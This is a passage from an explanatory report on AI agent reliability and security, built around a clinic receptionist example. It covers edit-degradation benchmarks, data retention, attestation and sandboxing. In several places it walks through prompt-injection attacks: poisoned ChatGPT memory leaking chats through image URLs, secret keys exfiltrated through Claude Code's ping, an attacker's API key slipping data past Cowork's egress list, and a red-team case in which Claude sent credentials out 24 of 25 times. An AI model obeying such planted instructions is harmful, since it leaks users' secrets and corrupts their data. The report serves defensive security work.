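| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

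A short test would have missed some large differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were about 16 points apart after 20. The versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 in the table are 16 months apart, and the newer one dates from March 2026. Later models may do considerably better if improvement continues at that rate.

### Why 1.4% per edit is misleading

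If a model lost the same share r of the remaining content at every edit, a 25% loss over 20 edits would mean:

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.75, so r = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

That is about 1.4% per edit. In a clinic schedule with 200 appointments, each edit would make about three appointments wrong, which sounds like a small, steady error that staff could plan for.

The models' early edits did more damage than their later ones. A constant rate of damage would have left 87% after ten edits, but the three best models averaged 82%.

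The losses also came in jumps, with runs often losing almost nothing over several round trips and then 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These severe failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. The stronger models made about as many small errors as the weaker ones, but their severe failures came later and less often. Most runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro had no severe failures.

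A supervisor who checks only the first few edits will therefore learn little about the later ones. Out of 100 typical runs with GPT 5.4, about 14 had a severe failure in the first round trip, and another 41 had their first severe failure later.

The pattern makes a quick check after every edit a better use of a receptionist's time than a thorough check after a few edits. Suppose one edit damages 40 of the clinic's 200 appointments at random. If she compares ten appointments with the original, she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If every edit instead damaged three appointments, the same check would find an error only about one time in seven.

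### Which documents and conditions did better

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Python was the only domain where most models (17 of 19) met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 domains. More than 80% of all model and domain combinations ended with a score of 80% or lower.

Models did best with code, database designs and other repetitive, highly structured text. They did worse with ordinary prose, such as recipes and fiction, and with some specialised material, such as earnings statements and music notation. Reorganising a whole document, by splitting and merging it or sorting its contents into categories, was harder than making local changes. Regrouping the receptionist's schedule by doctor is one of these harder tasks, although the schedule's repetitive format should help.

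Several conditions affected the result:

- *Length of the document.* With GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) kept a score of 91.4% after 20 edits, while documents of about 10,000 tokens fell to 59.9%. This test covered five domains.
- *Number of edits.* In runs of 100 edits, GPT 5.4 fell below 60%. The damage slowed down but did not stop.
- *Variety of edits.* When GPT 5.4 repeated one pair of edits ten times, it kept 87.1%. When it switched between different edits on the same documents, it kept 66.9%.
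- *Irrelevant files.* Removing the files that the task didn't need raised the final scores of four OpenAI models by about 3 to 8 points.
- *Tools.* The same four models did worse when they could read and write files and run code, by 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 lost only about 3 points.

The effect of tools is surprising, because a program can change one line and leave everything else alone. But the models often didn't use tools that way. GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits by running code and most of the rest by writing out files itself. The tool setup was also basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but it gives no measurements of such systems.

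Other benchmarks suggest that the problem extends beyond this setup. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word files, and even the strongest scored lower when combining several edits than when making one. In *DocOps* (2026), which also used files in their original formats, agents did substantially worse on tasks that required them to track earlier changes and preserve the file's structure.

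Damage is also harder to notice when content is wrong rather than missing. A receptionist can see that a schedule is 30 appointments short, but has to read it closely to notice that 30 appointments show the wrong time. Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries to separate the two kinds of damage. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss with two of the weakest models, but only 22–27% with the two Claude models.

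These results apply less directly when the clinic's agent deletes one row at a time, because its tool doesn't rewrite the other 199 rows and so can't change them by accident. The risk returns when the receptionist asks for a reorganised copy and the clinic starts to work from it.

### One bad entry in stored memory

Some agents save notes, such as a user's preferences or facts about a project, for later sessions. If one of those notes is false, the error outlasts the conversation that produced it.

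*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac. Text planted in a document or website caused ChatGPT to save the attacker's instructions in its "Memories" feature, which is supposed to hold the user's preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data.

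The attack damaged integrity first, because an outsider changed a store that the app treated as trusted, and that change led to the loss of confidentiality. If the app had been able to contact only approved servers, the conversations might have stayed private, but the false memory would still have been there to influence every later answer.

At the clinic, a false memory could do harm even if no data leaks. Suppose an email falsely says, "Please note that Dr Brandt no longer works on Fridays," and the agent saves this as a fact about the clinic. Three weeks later, the receptionist asks it to tidy up the calendar, and it moves all of Dr Brandt's Friday patients. Deleting the email would not help, because the agent is relying on its own note. Unless the agent uses persistent labels, nothing marks the note as untrusted.

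The ChatGPT case proves that this path exists, but it doesn't show how often attacks along it succeed. Girrens and Wang's test of stored data was too weak to answer that question. DELEGATE-52 offers some evidence about honest errors, finding that about 8% of edits with scores below 20% were impossible to carry out because earlier mistakes had removed or changed something the task needed. The gain from removing irrelevant files is also a reason to keep an agent's memory small, since even accurate notes can distract a model.

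### What each check can prove

A *digital signature* is a code that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the secret key's holder signed exactly this message. If the clinic required Maria to sign her emails, a forger couldn't cancel her appointment without her secret key. But if she sent a cancellation and then changed her mind, its signature would still be valid. An attacker could even resend that email a month later to cancel a new appointment, unless the signed text gave the date of the appointment she meant to cancel.

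A *provenance record* is a history of where an entry came from and who has changed it. The record for Maria's appointment might show that the receptionist entered it after a phone call on 3 October, but it can't show whether the receptionist heard the date correctly. Provenance records are most useful once someone has discovered an error, because the clinic can then look up every change that depended on the wrong entry. The clinic can undo the damage from the note about Dr Brandt only if the record lists the email as the note's source, and not just the agent that saved it.

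The agent must not be able to edit this history. Signatures have a similar weakness if the agent's program signs whatever the agent writes. The regrouped schedule would then carry a valid signature even though it contains the wrong time.

The program can check the data's *timestamp*, which records when someone wrote or last changed them, but age alone doesn't show whether data are still correct. A patient's date of birth is still right after 30 years, while a free appointment slot may be gone after five minutes. The agent should reread any entry that changes quickly just before acting on it.

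A short gap remains between reading and acting. The appointment table can close it if each row has a version number that increases with every change. The program then sends a conditional request:

delete row 212 only if its version is still 7

If the receptionist has edited the row in the meantime, the version is 8 and the request fails. The version check catches only changes that have been entered in the table. If Maria has just phoned and the receptionist hasn't typed anything yet, the row is still at version 7 and the deletion goes through.

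Ordinary code should make this comparison. Toloka, a company that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reads records back more often, but warns that this doesn't prove the model judged them correctly. An agent can fetch the right row again and still mistake Martin for Maria.

Comparing data with an *authoritative record*, the one the clinic has agreed to rely on, can catch that mistake. Before deleting a row, the program could require its patient number to match the number in Maria's file. It could also read the branch name from the connected table and refuse to delete the row if that isn't the branch named in the task. The agent's own notes can't serve as the authoritative record because they may contain the same mistake. Neither can a second copy of the table if the clinic made it after the error.

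The remaining check compares the data before and after an edit. For a deletion, the program can save the table, run the request and test two conditions:

rows missing afterwards = {row 212}

rows added or changed = none

If both hold, the edit did what the agent requested and nothing else, but the request may still have been wrong. When the agent deleted Martin's appointment instead of Maria's, it asked to delete his row and only that row disappeared, so the comparison would not have revealed the mistake. The comparison has to be used together with the check of the patient number.

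For the regrouped schedule, the program can ignore the order and check that every appointment still has the same patient, doctor and time. Free text is harder to check, because an edit may legitimately change the wording. Asking another model whether the meaning has survived is less dependable. When Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 as a judge, its ratings had an overall correlation of 0.63 with those of their specialised programs. The correlation was only 0.47 for documents close to the original in length, where the errors are less obvious. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors.

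*PatchWrite* (2026) makes the comparison easier by letting a writing agent change only a marked part of a scientific manuscript. The system keeps the change if the document still compiles and passes a check of its evidence, and otherwise restores the earlier version. In a stress test with deliberate faults, this raised a measure of preserved content from 0 to 1, the maximum. The test used prepared edits instead of edits from a live model, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how useful an agent would be under it. The paper also does not establish whether the method would work as well with other checks, such as a software test suite. Limiting an agent to checked procedures is a broader remedy that also applies to destructive actions.

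### When the appointment table itself is wrong

All of these checks can succeed while the agent tells Maria the wrong thing. Suppose she booked an appointment for the 21st, but the receptionist entered it for the 14th. The provenance record correctly lists the receptionist as the source. The row is current because nobody has changed it since. The patient number matches Maria's file, and the agent has edited nothing, so there is no faulty change to find. The agent reads the entered date and sends a reminder for the 14th.

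The clinic could find the error only with evidence from outside the table, such as a recording of the phone call or a confirmation that Maria read when she booked. Without either, Maria is probably the first person who could notice the error, when the reminder arrives.

The patient replies that her appointment is on the 21st. The program now has a trusted record with the wrong date and an untrusted email with the right one. Always preferring the trusted source would keep the error, but always accepting any email in the patient's name would let a forger move her appointment.

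The agent can't tell from the two dates alone which is right, but the program can handle the conflict differently from an ordinary request. It could let any email from a patient's known address put that patient's appointment on hold and alert the receptionist, while only the receptionist may change the date. A forger could then cause some extra work but couldn't take Maria's slot. The drawback is that the receptionist has to phone the patient each time, even when the patient has simply misremembered the date.

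She has to correct the table as well as answer the email. Schneier complains that AI assistants have no mechanism for correcting the source of an error, and that applies here. If the agent apologises to Maria but notes the right date only in its current context, it will read the 14th from the table in its next session and send her another wrong reminder.

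## Where the model runs, and what that choice protects

Maria's email about the wrong date contains her name and a medical appointment, and the clinic may not want another company to read it. One response is to choose carefully where the model runs. What that achieves depends on three locations that people often confuse:

- *Inference* is the work of running the model to produce output. The computer that does it has the whole context in readable form.
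- *Tools* may run somewhere else. The clinic's delete function might run on a server in the back office while the model runs in a data centre abroad.
- *Stored data* include the appointment table, the mailbox, and any logs or transcripts that the agent's work leaves behind.

Moving one of these does not move the others. For example, customers of Anthropic's Managed Agents service can run the agent's tools in sandboxes on their own computers, but according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the session transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Work on a person's own machine can also leave copies elsewhere. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation audit how its staff use Claude, and the sessions it captures on their machines are kept for six years by default.

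Even when a customer can choose a country, the choice may cover only where data are stored. A British clinic that is an OpenAI business customer can pick the United Kingdom for storage, but OpenAI may still run the model elsewhere. Of the ten regions OpenAI lists, only the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates offer both storage and inference. With a "Global" deployment in Microsoft's Foundry service, stored data likewise stay in the chosen geography, but the model may run in any region where Microsoft offers it.

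### The provider's ordinary service

In the simplest arrangement, the clinic's program sends the context to the company that made the model. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the model needs readable input, so the provider's computers decrypt it. The provider can then technically read everything in the context, including table rows about patients who never wrote to the clinic. Its terms determine whether anyone may read the text and how long the provider keeps it.

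By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. It does not train models on the data unless the customer agrees. Some functions store more. For example, if the clinic uses OpenAI's interface for saved conversations, OpenAI keeps their content until the clinic deletes it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company also usually keeps data from programs that call its models for up to 30 days, but it may keep a session flagged for misuse for up to two years.

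Others can obtain stored text even if nobody at the provider reads it. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists data breaches, subpoenas and search warrants as ways this might happen. According to the guide, consumer apps keep even "temporary" chats for a time, 72 hours for Google's Gemini and 30 days for ChatGPT and Claude. A receptionist who pastes Maria's email into one of these chats leaves a copy there, regardless of the terms of the clinic's business contract.

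Business customers can apply for *zero data retention*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises approved customers that the company does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. However, OpenAI keeps an image if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw zero retention for a particular model after giving the customer written notice. Any outside service the agent contacts keeps data on its own terms.

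Providers have a reason to keep logs, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Anthropic gives this example in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* to explain why, in June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention.

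By September Anthropic had announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data will sit in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on the models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also uses storage under the customer's control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers need staff to deal with alerts about possible misuse, because Anthropic's version sends the alerts to them. Unlike a large bank, a clinic with one receptionist probably doesn't have such staff.

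### A private account with a cloud company

The clinic can also use the model through its own account with a cloud company. For its AI service, Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies the model maker's software into accounts that only AWS operates. AWS says that the model maker has no access to these accounts and therefore cannot see prompts or answers. The clinic then has to trust AWS, instead of the model maker, with its patients' emails.

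What AWS keeps depends on the model. It retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it normally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review anything an automated classifier flags. Eligible customers have an exemption until the end of 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If a clinic without the exemption sets its account to zero retention, Bedrock refuses its requests to Fable 5, so a programmer who switches models can't accidentally weaken the clinic's policy.

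Microsoft's Foundry service works in a similar way. OpenAI cannot see the prompts, but authorised Microsoft employees may read samples that the monitoring system has flagged. Microsoft-approved customers can turn this storage off and then check that the `ContentLogging` setting is "false". The clinic can't inspect the logging software, so it still has to rely on Microsoft's report about its own system.

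Products with similar names can differ in who holds the customer's data. With Amazon Bedrock, retained data stay with AWS, but with Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles them. Terms also change quickly. In June 2026, AWS offered certain models only to customers who allowed it to share their data with the model's maker. Under its current documentation, AWS does not share the data and does the reviewing itself. A clinic that relies on these terms has to reread them, particularly when it changes models.

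### Hardware that proves which software it runs

So far the clinic has relied on a company's word. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced a cloud service in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, explains why this is unsatisfactory. Outside researchers usually can't check a cloud service's claim that it doesn't log certain data. A new software version may add logging by mistake, and an engineer repairing an outage may copy customers' data while backing up a server.

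Private Cloud Compute (PCC) replaces part of this trust with *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running. The process has six steps.

1. Publication. Apple computes a *measurement* of each software release, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It enters the measurement in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
2. Measurement. When a PCC server starts, its hardware measures the software it loads. The server accepts only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while it is running.
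3. Signature. The hardware signs the measurement and links it to the server's public encryption key. The matching decryption key cannot leave the server's security chip.
4. Check. The user's phone verifies the signature and the server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware. It also looks for the measurement in the public log.
5. Release. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request with that server's key. The machines that pass the request along cannot read it.
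6. Deletion. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The phone's rule can be written as a single condition:

send the request only if the certificate and signature are valid and measurement ∈ public log

If Apple secretly installed a version that saved every prompt, that version's measurement would be missing from the log and phones would refuse to send it anything. Apple could add the version to the log, but researchers could then discover that it saves prompts, because Apple also promises to publish the software within 90 days. Phones may therefore use a release for some time before outsiders can examine it.

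A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it protects data, so the user still depends on researchers to read the code and notice a bug that leaks data. Whether data must be retained also depends on what the service does. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, accepts that Apple could avoid retaining data if it used the servers only for inference. If Apple also trained models there, some data would have to remain.

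Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a server might defeat some of its protections and extract the data it is processing. Private Cloud Compute therefore makes it hard to pick out a particular person's requests. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, the request doesn't identify the user, and the phone encrypts it for only some of the servers. Someone who broke into one server would get a small share of all requests but could not choose whose requests they got.

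In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it does not control the whole machine. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes Nvidia, Intel and Google hardware that together support *confidential computing*, which protects a running program's data from the operator of the machine. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires the attestation to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's product should not be enough to fake it.

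Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined Apple's controls for setting up PCC servers, but Apple's *SOC 3* report (2026) covers only the year to April, before the move to Google. 9to5Mac (2026) found that some features ask users for permission before sending data to Google Cloud.

Attestation would also protect one kind of integrity, because the clinic could verify that nobody had swapped the model or its software for another version. Attestation would not show whether the input was true or the answer correct. If the model reads a forged cancellation and requests the deletion of Maria's appointment, the attestation is still valid, because the approved software produced that request.

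Attestation also stops protecting data once the agent sends them elsewhere. Suppose the clinic adds a web search tool, and Maria emails to ask whether she may take her usual tablets before Thursday's examination. The agent searches for the tablets, the examination and her diagnosis together. The search company now has all three, although nobody who runs the model could read her email. The agent might also paste the whole email into a public chatbot to get a better answer. How much leaves the clinic depends on what the model puts in the query. Attested inference therefore suits summarising an email much better than it suits an agent that contacts outside services. OpenAI's healthcare terms reflect this difference, since they exclude live web search but can cover searches of stored pages.

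### A model on the clinic's own computer

The clinic could avoid cloud providers by running the model itself. Olejnik, in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, recommends this because "Your data never leaves your device". That is true of inference, since no provider receives the prompt and there are no retention terms to follow. EFF also considers local models generally the most private option, but warns that data can still leak to third parties if the model uses other tools or searches the web.

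The program that displays the answer can leak data as well. PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* describes a flaw in Ollama, a popular application for running models locally. Its chat window treated the model's output as if it were part of a web page. An attack on such a window could work as follows:

1. The user gives the model a document in which an attacker has hidden an instruction.
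2. The model follows the instruction and writes the code for an image. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains private text from the conversation.
3. The chat window tries to load the image and so sends the private text to that server.

The poisoned ChatGPT memory sent conversations out by the same route. The model in this example only writes text, and the application connects to the internet. Moving the model to another computer would therefore not fix the flaw, but the developer can fix it by displaying the output as plain text or blocking the window from loading outside content.

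PromptArmor lists 20 flaws it found in commercial AI products and attributes none of them to where the model ran. Nine were at least partly due to how the application displayed output. Most of the others involved weak approval steps. The company sells monitoring for such flaws and chose the examples from its own research, so the list doesn't show how common each kind is. The Ollama case alone shows that running a model locally isn't enough to keep data on the device.

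Running a model locally also makes the clinic responsible for security work that a provider would normally handle. PromptArmor points out that the clinic must protect the computer that runs the model, and that a downloaded model file may contain malware. "Local" software may also use a remote model for harder requests, as Siri does. EFF suggests disconnecting the device from the internet to see whether the feature still works.

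### What a smaller model may cost

Models that fit on an office computer are much smaller than the ones large providers run. If the smaller models make more mistakes, switching to one would make the clinic's data more confidential but less trustworthy. Suppose the agent handles 200 emails a week, and a provider's model mishandles 1% of them while the local model mishandles 3%. Switching would remove one company from the list of possible readers but add four mishandled emails a week.

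These percentages are invented, but the document-editing tests by Laban and colleagues give some idea of real differences. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, did more damage than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but less than OpenAI's older GPT 5, so a downloadable model can beat one that runs only on a provider's servers. However, Kimi K2.5 is far too large for an ordinary office computer, and a model the clinic could run would probably do worse.

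Those tests included no attacks, so they don't show which models resist prompt injection better. For a fair comparison, the clinic would have to give a local and a hosted model the same tools, emails and hidden instructions, and count how many ordinary tasks each model completed. A model too weak to carry out the receptionist's request may also fail to carry out the attacker's, which would make it look safer than it is.

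The program around the model can make up for some of the model's weakness. In Girrens and Wang's tests, hardly any attacks succeeded against a small OpenAI model that planned before reading outside data, though it completed only about half of its tasks. Label checks may also reduce a weaker model's usefulness more, since in Costa and colleagues' tests the protected agent lost more tasks with GPT-4o than with the stronger o1. None of these models was running locally, so the results don't show what trade-off the clinic would face, but they suggest that the clinic should test a local model on its own emails before letting the model delete appointments.

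### One wrong cancellation in four arrangements

Maria emails to cancel her Thursday appointment. The agent looks up "Keller" and puts both her row and Martin's into the context. The table shows who else could read that context, assuming the clinic has no special retention agreement.

| Where the model runs | Who outside the clinic could read the context | What may remain there | What the clinic takes on trust |
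|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's ordinary service | the model's provider | logs, usually for up to 30 days | the provider's word about access and deletion |
| Private cloud account | the cloud company, but not the model's maker | nothing, or logs for up to 30 days, depending on the model | the cloud company's word about access and deletion |
| Attested cloud hardware | nobody, if the hardware and software work as described | nothing after the answer | the hardware makers and the people who inspect the software |
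| The clinic's own computer | nobody, as far as inference is concerned | nothing outside the clinic | its own security and the source of the model file |

The company that hosts the clinic's mailbox can read Maria's email in every case, because the mailbox stays where it was.

Suppose the model confuses the two patients and sends a request to delete Martin's row. The clinic's program receives the request and runs the delete function on the clinic's server with the clinic's permissions. Martin loses his appointment in all four arrangements. With attested hardware, the clinic could at least prove which software produced the request.

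## What a sandbox enforces, and for which property

A sandbox restricts the code that carries out the model's requests, such as the clinic's delete function. It usually contains the tools but not the model. Octopus Deploy, a company that sells software for releasing programs, gives examples from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others in which the model runs as an ordinary service and the sandbox contains only the code that the model's requests trigger.

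Octopus Deploy also argues that the word "sandbox" has little meaning for an agent with a narrow job and a few fixed tools, because ordinary access rules can already protect each tool. The clinic's agent has been like this so far. A sandbox matters more when an agent may run programs that the model writes. Suppose the clinic adds a tool for running such programs, so that the agent can regroup the schedule by doctor with a short script. The clinic copies the week's schedule into a folder, the agent's *workspace*, and sets up a sandbox to confine the script to that folder.

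### One request, step by step

A script can open a file or a network connection only through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk and the network. A sandbox uses this dependence to restrict what the script can do.

1. Request. The script asks to open a file outside the workspace, for example last year's billing records.
2. Interception. The request reaches a monitor outside the script's own process. For files, the monitor is usually part of the kernel. For network connections, it is often a *proxy*, a separate program that all traffic has to pass through.
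3. Check. The monitor compares the request with a policy that lists what the script may do.
4. Result. If the policy permits the request, the kernel opens the file. Otherwise the script gets an error, which the agent's program adds to the model's context like any other tool result.

The rule has three parts:

permit the request only if (process, operation, target) ∈ policy

The monitor checks which process made a request, whether the request is to read or write, and which file or address it targets, but not why it was made. After an error, the model may write a different script that tries to get the same access another way, so the monitor has to catch later attempts too.

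Security engineers call such a checker a *reference monitor*, as Biba did. Digital Guardian, in *A Tribute to a Change Agent*, credits the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force.

### When the monitor can be relied on

Every request has to pass through the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which some did not. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. Text hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the computer name it gave to `ping`. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server.

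A longer list of suspicious commands would not have solved the general problem. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) explains that the agent's program can inspect the command it starts but can't control any other program that command starts. An operating system's monitor covers every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA also recommends limiting name lookups to trusted servers.

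The agent must not be able to change the monitor or its policy either. GitLab, whose platform stores source code and runs automated jobs on it, offers agents that work in such jobs. According to an earlier edition of GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox's settings file was in a folder where the agent could write. A later change, GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, moved the file to a folder closed to the agent.

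A program that can make exceptions to the sandbox creates a similar weakness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get this process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine and had no such process.

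Even a monitor that checks everything and that nobody can alter may enforce the wrong policy. The receptionist might want the agent to change only the appointments of the patient who wrote to it. But if all appointments are in one file, the operating system can only permit or forbid writing to the whole file, because it can't tell Maria's row from Martin's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a *semantic gap*, because people express their rules in terms such as "sensitive" or "harmful", while the operating system works with files and connections. Some researchers use a language model to translate instructions into formal rules, but they usually don't validate the translation.

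CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a gym agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. The coalition treats access to a service and permissions within it as separate problems. A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach the booking system, but another check has to limit what it may do there. For the clinic, the delete tool would check the patient number.

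### What the rules protect

NVIDIA's guidance mainly addresses prompt injection against programming agents. It requires three controls and recommends several others. The ranking is based on the experience of NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, and NVIDIA gives no measurements to support it. The table applies the five main rules to the two properties.

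| Rule | Confidentiality | Integrity | NVIDIA's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on reading | keeps other files out of the agent's context | keeps out some planted or outdated files | recommended |
| Limits on writing | prevents some changes that would redirect data | protects files outside the workspace | mandatory |
| Egress list | blocks sending data to unlisted addresses | blocks remote control and downloads from unlisted addresses | mandatory |
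| Protected configuration files | prevents changes that would open a way out for data | prevents lasting changes to the agent's behaviour | mandatory |
| Separate kernel | protects the rest of the computer from being read | protects the rest of the computer from being changed | recommended |

Read limits mostly protect confidentiality. If the script can't open the billing records, they never enter the context, and the model can't later disclose them by mistake. Read limits do less for integrity. They can stop the agent from picking up last year's schedule in another folder, but they can't keep out a forged email, because the agent has to read the inbox.

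Some sandboxes restrict reading very little. GitLab's sandbox blocks the folder that holds a user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Claude Code's sandbox generally allows reading. NVIDIA recommends allowing reads outside the workspace only where the agent needs them, and ideally only while the sandbox is starting up.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told the agent to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that the model had little reason for suspicion, since the instruction came from its user. A read limit would have kept the file out of reach, and an egress rule would have blocked the transfer, whether or not the model detected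 the attack.

Limits on writing mainly serve integrity. Some files contain commands the computer runs automatically, for example each time the user opens a command window. An agent that can change such a file can add a command that later runs outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions. Write limits can also protect confidentiality, because an attacker who changes a web address in a settings file may be able to redirect private data to their own server.

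Inside the workspace, the agent may normally write anything. If the script puts Martin's appointment at the wrong time, it has not broken the write rule. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the folder a user has opened to Cowork. Users can therefore open a folder for reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion. The third setting would stop a script from deleting the schedule, but presumably not from filling it with wrong times.

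### Files that configure the agent

Some files in the workspace need more protection than the rest because they determine how the agent behaves in future. They include standing instructions to the model and *hooks*, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as when the user submits a prompt. NVIDIA wants only the user to edit these files, by hand, and the agent to be unable to change them even with the user's approval.

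Hooks often run outside the sandbox. An agent could obey every file and network rule while writing a hook, and a trusted program could then run that hook with greater permissions. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. The agent damages integrity by changing the file, and running the hook can then damage confidentiality or integrity. If a programmer copies the project to another computer, the hook is copied too.

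A harmful configuration file may also be in the project before the agent starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a project's settings, and a programmer downloaded the project to review it. Claude Code read the settings and ran the hook before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such files.

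The configuration file for GitLab's agents can include a setup script. GitLab warns that this script runs outside the sandbox, with an access token belonging to whoever starts the job. Anyone with permission to edit the file can therefore influence what runs under a colleague's name. Protecting the file from the agent does not solve this, because the person who edits it may be careless or malicious.

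### What an allowed address grants

An egress list specifies the addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact. For confidentiality, it stops a script from sending the schedule to an address that isn't on the list. For integrity, it stops an outsider from controlling the sandbox remotely and blocks downloads of malicious software from unlisted sites. It does not ensure that data from permitted sources is accurate. The clinic has to allow its mail server, which will deliver a forged cancellation along with the genuine ones.

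NVIDIA's red team tried to break into several agents and described the results in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026). The red team found that strict egress rules slowed the attackers and made their attacks less reliable. The attackers had to work through the agent itself, which sometimes began to refuse their requests. But they could often still talk the agent into revealing passwords and keys in its chat replies. The egress rules blocked the direct route out but left the chat open because the agent's users needed it.

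Even a list with one entry can permit more than its owner intended. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work at all, so its egress list included their address. An outside party reported the following attack to Anthropic:

1. The attacker gets a file into the user's workspace. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions and reads other files in the workspace.
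3. Claude uploads those files to Anthropic, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees a permitted address and lets the upload through. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", Anthropic writes. The company had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent everything the service at that address can do:

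what the list permits = functions of service 1 ∪ … ∪ functions of service n

Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the proxy also require that any request to Anthropic's servers carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic could add this check because it knows its own service well. A customer who puts someone else's service on the list may not know all of the service's functions, and its owner may add new ones.

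A long list of allowed addresses makes it harder to keep data from leaving the sandbox. The current edition of GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes an optional list of more than 100 addresses that programmers often need. The list includes Amazon's storage service, where any customer can receive files, and a GitHub site for publishing short texts. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that attackers could use it to get data out. Administrators can also stop individual projects from adding their own addresses.

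The functions of a permitted service can damage data as easily as disclose it. If the clinic's table is an online service, the sandbox has to allow access to its address, which may accept requests to read or delete a row. A proxy that checks only the address will allow both kinds of request.

### Containers and virtual machines

File and network rules depend on the kernel that enforces them. A *container* gives a program its own view of the files and running processes, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel. Code inside the container may be able to exploit a flaw in that kernel and take over the host. A *virtual machine* imitates a complete computer and has its own kernel, so an attack on that kernel doesn't give direct control of the host.

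NVIDIA recommends virtual machines where possible, since agents routinely run unpredictable code. It considers gVisor, a program that handles requests that would otherwise go directly to the host's kernel, better than sharing the kernel but possibly weaker than a virtual machine. The extra computing time a virtual machine needs is often small compared with the time the model takes to answer.

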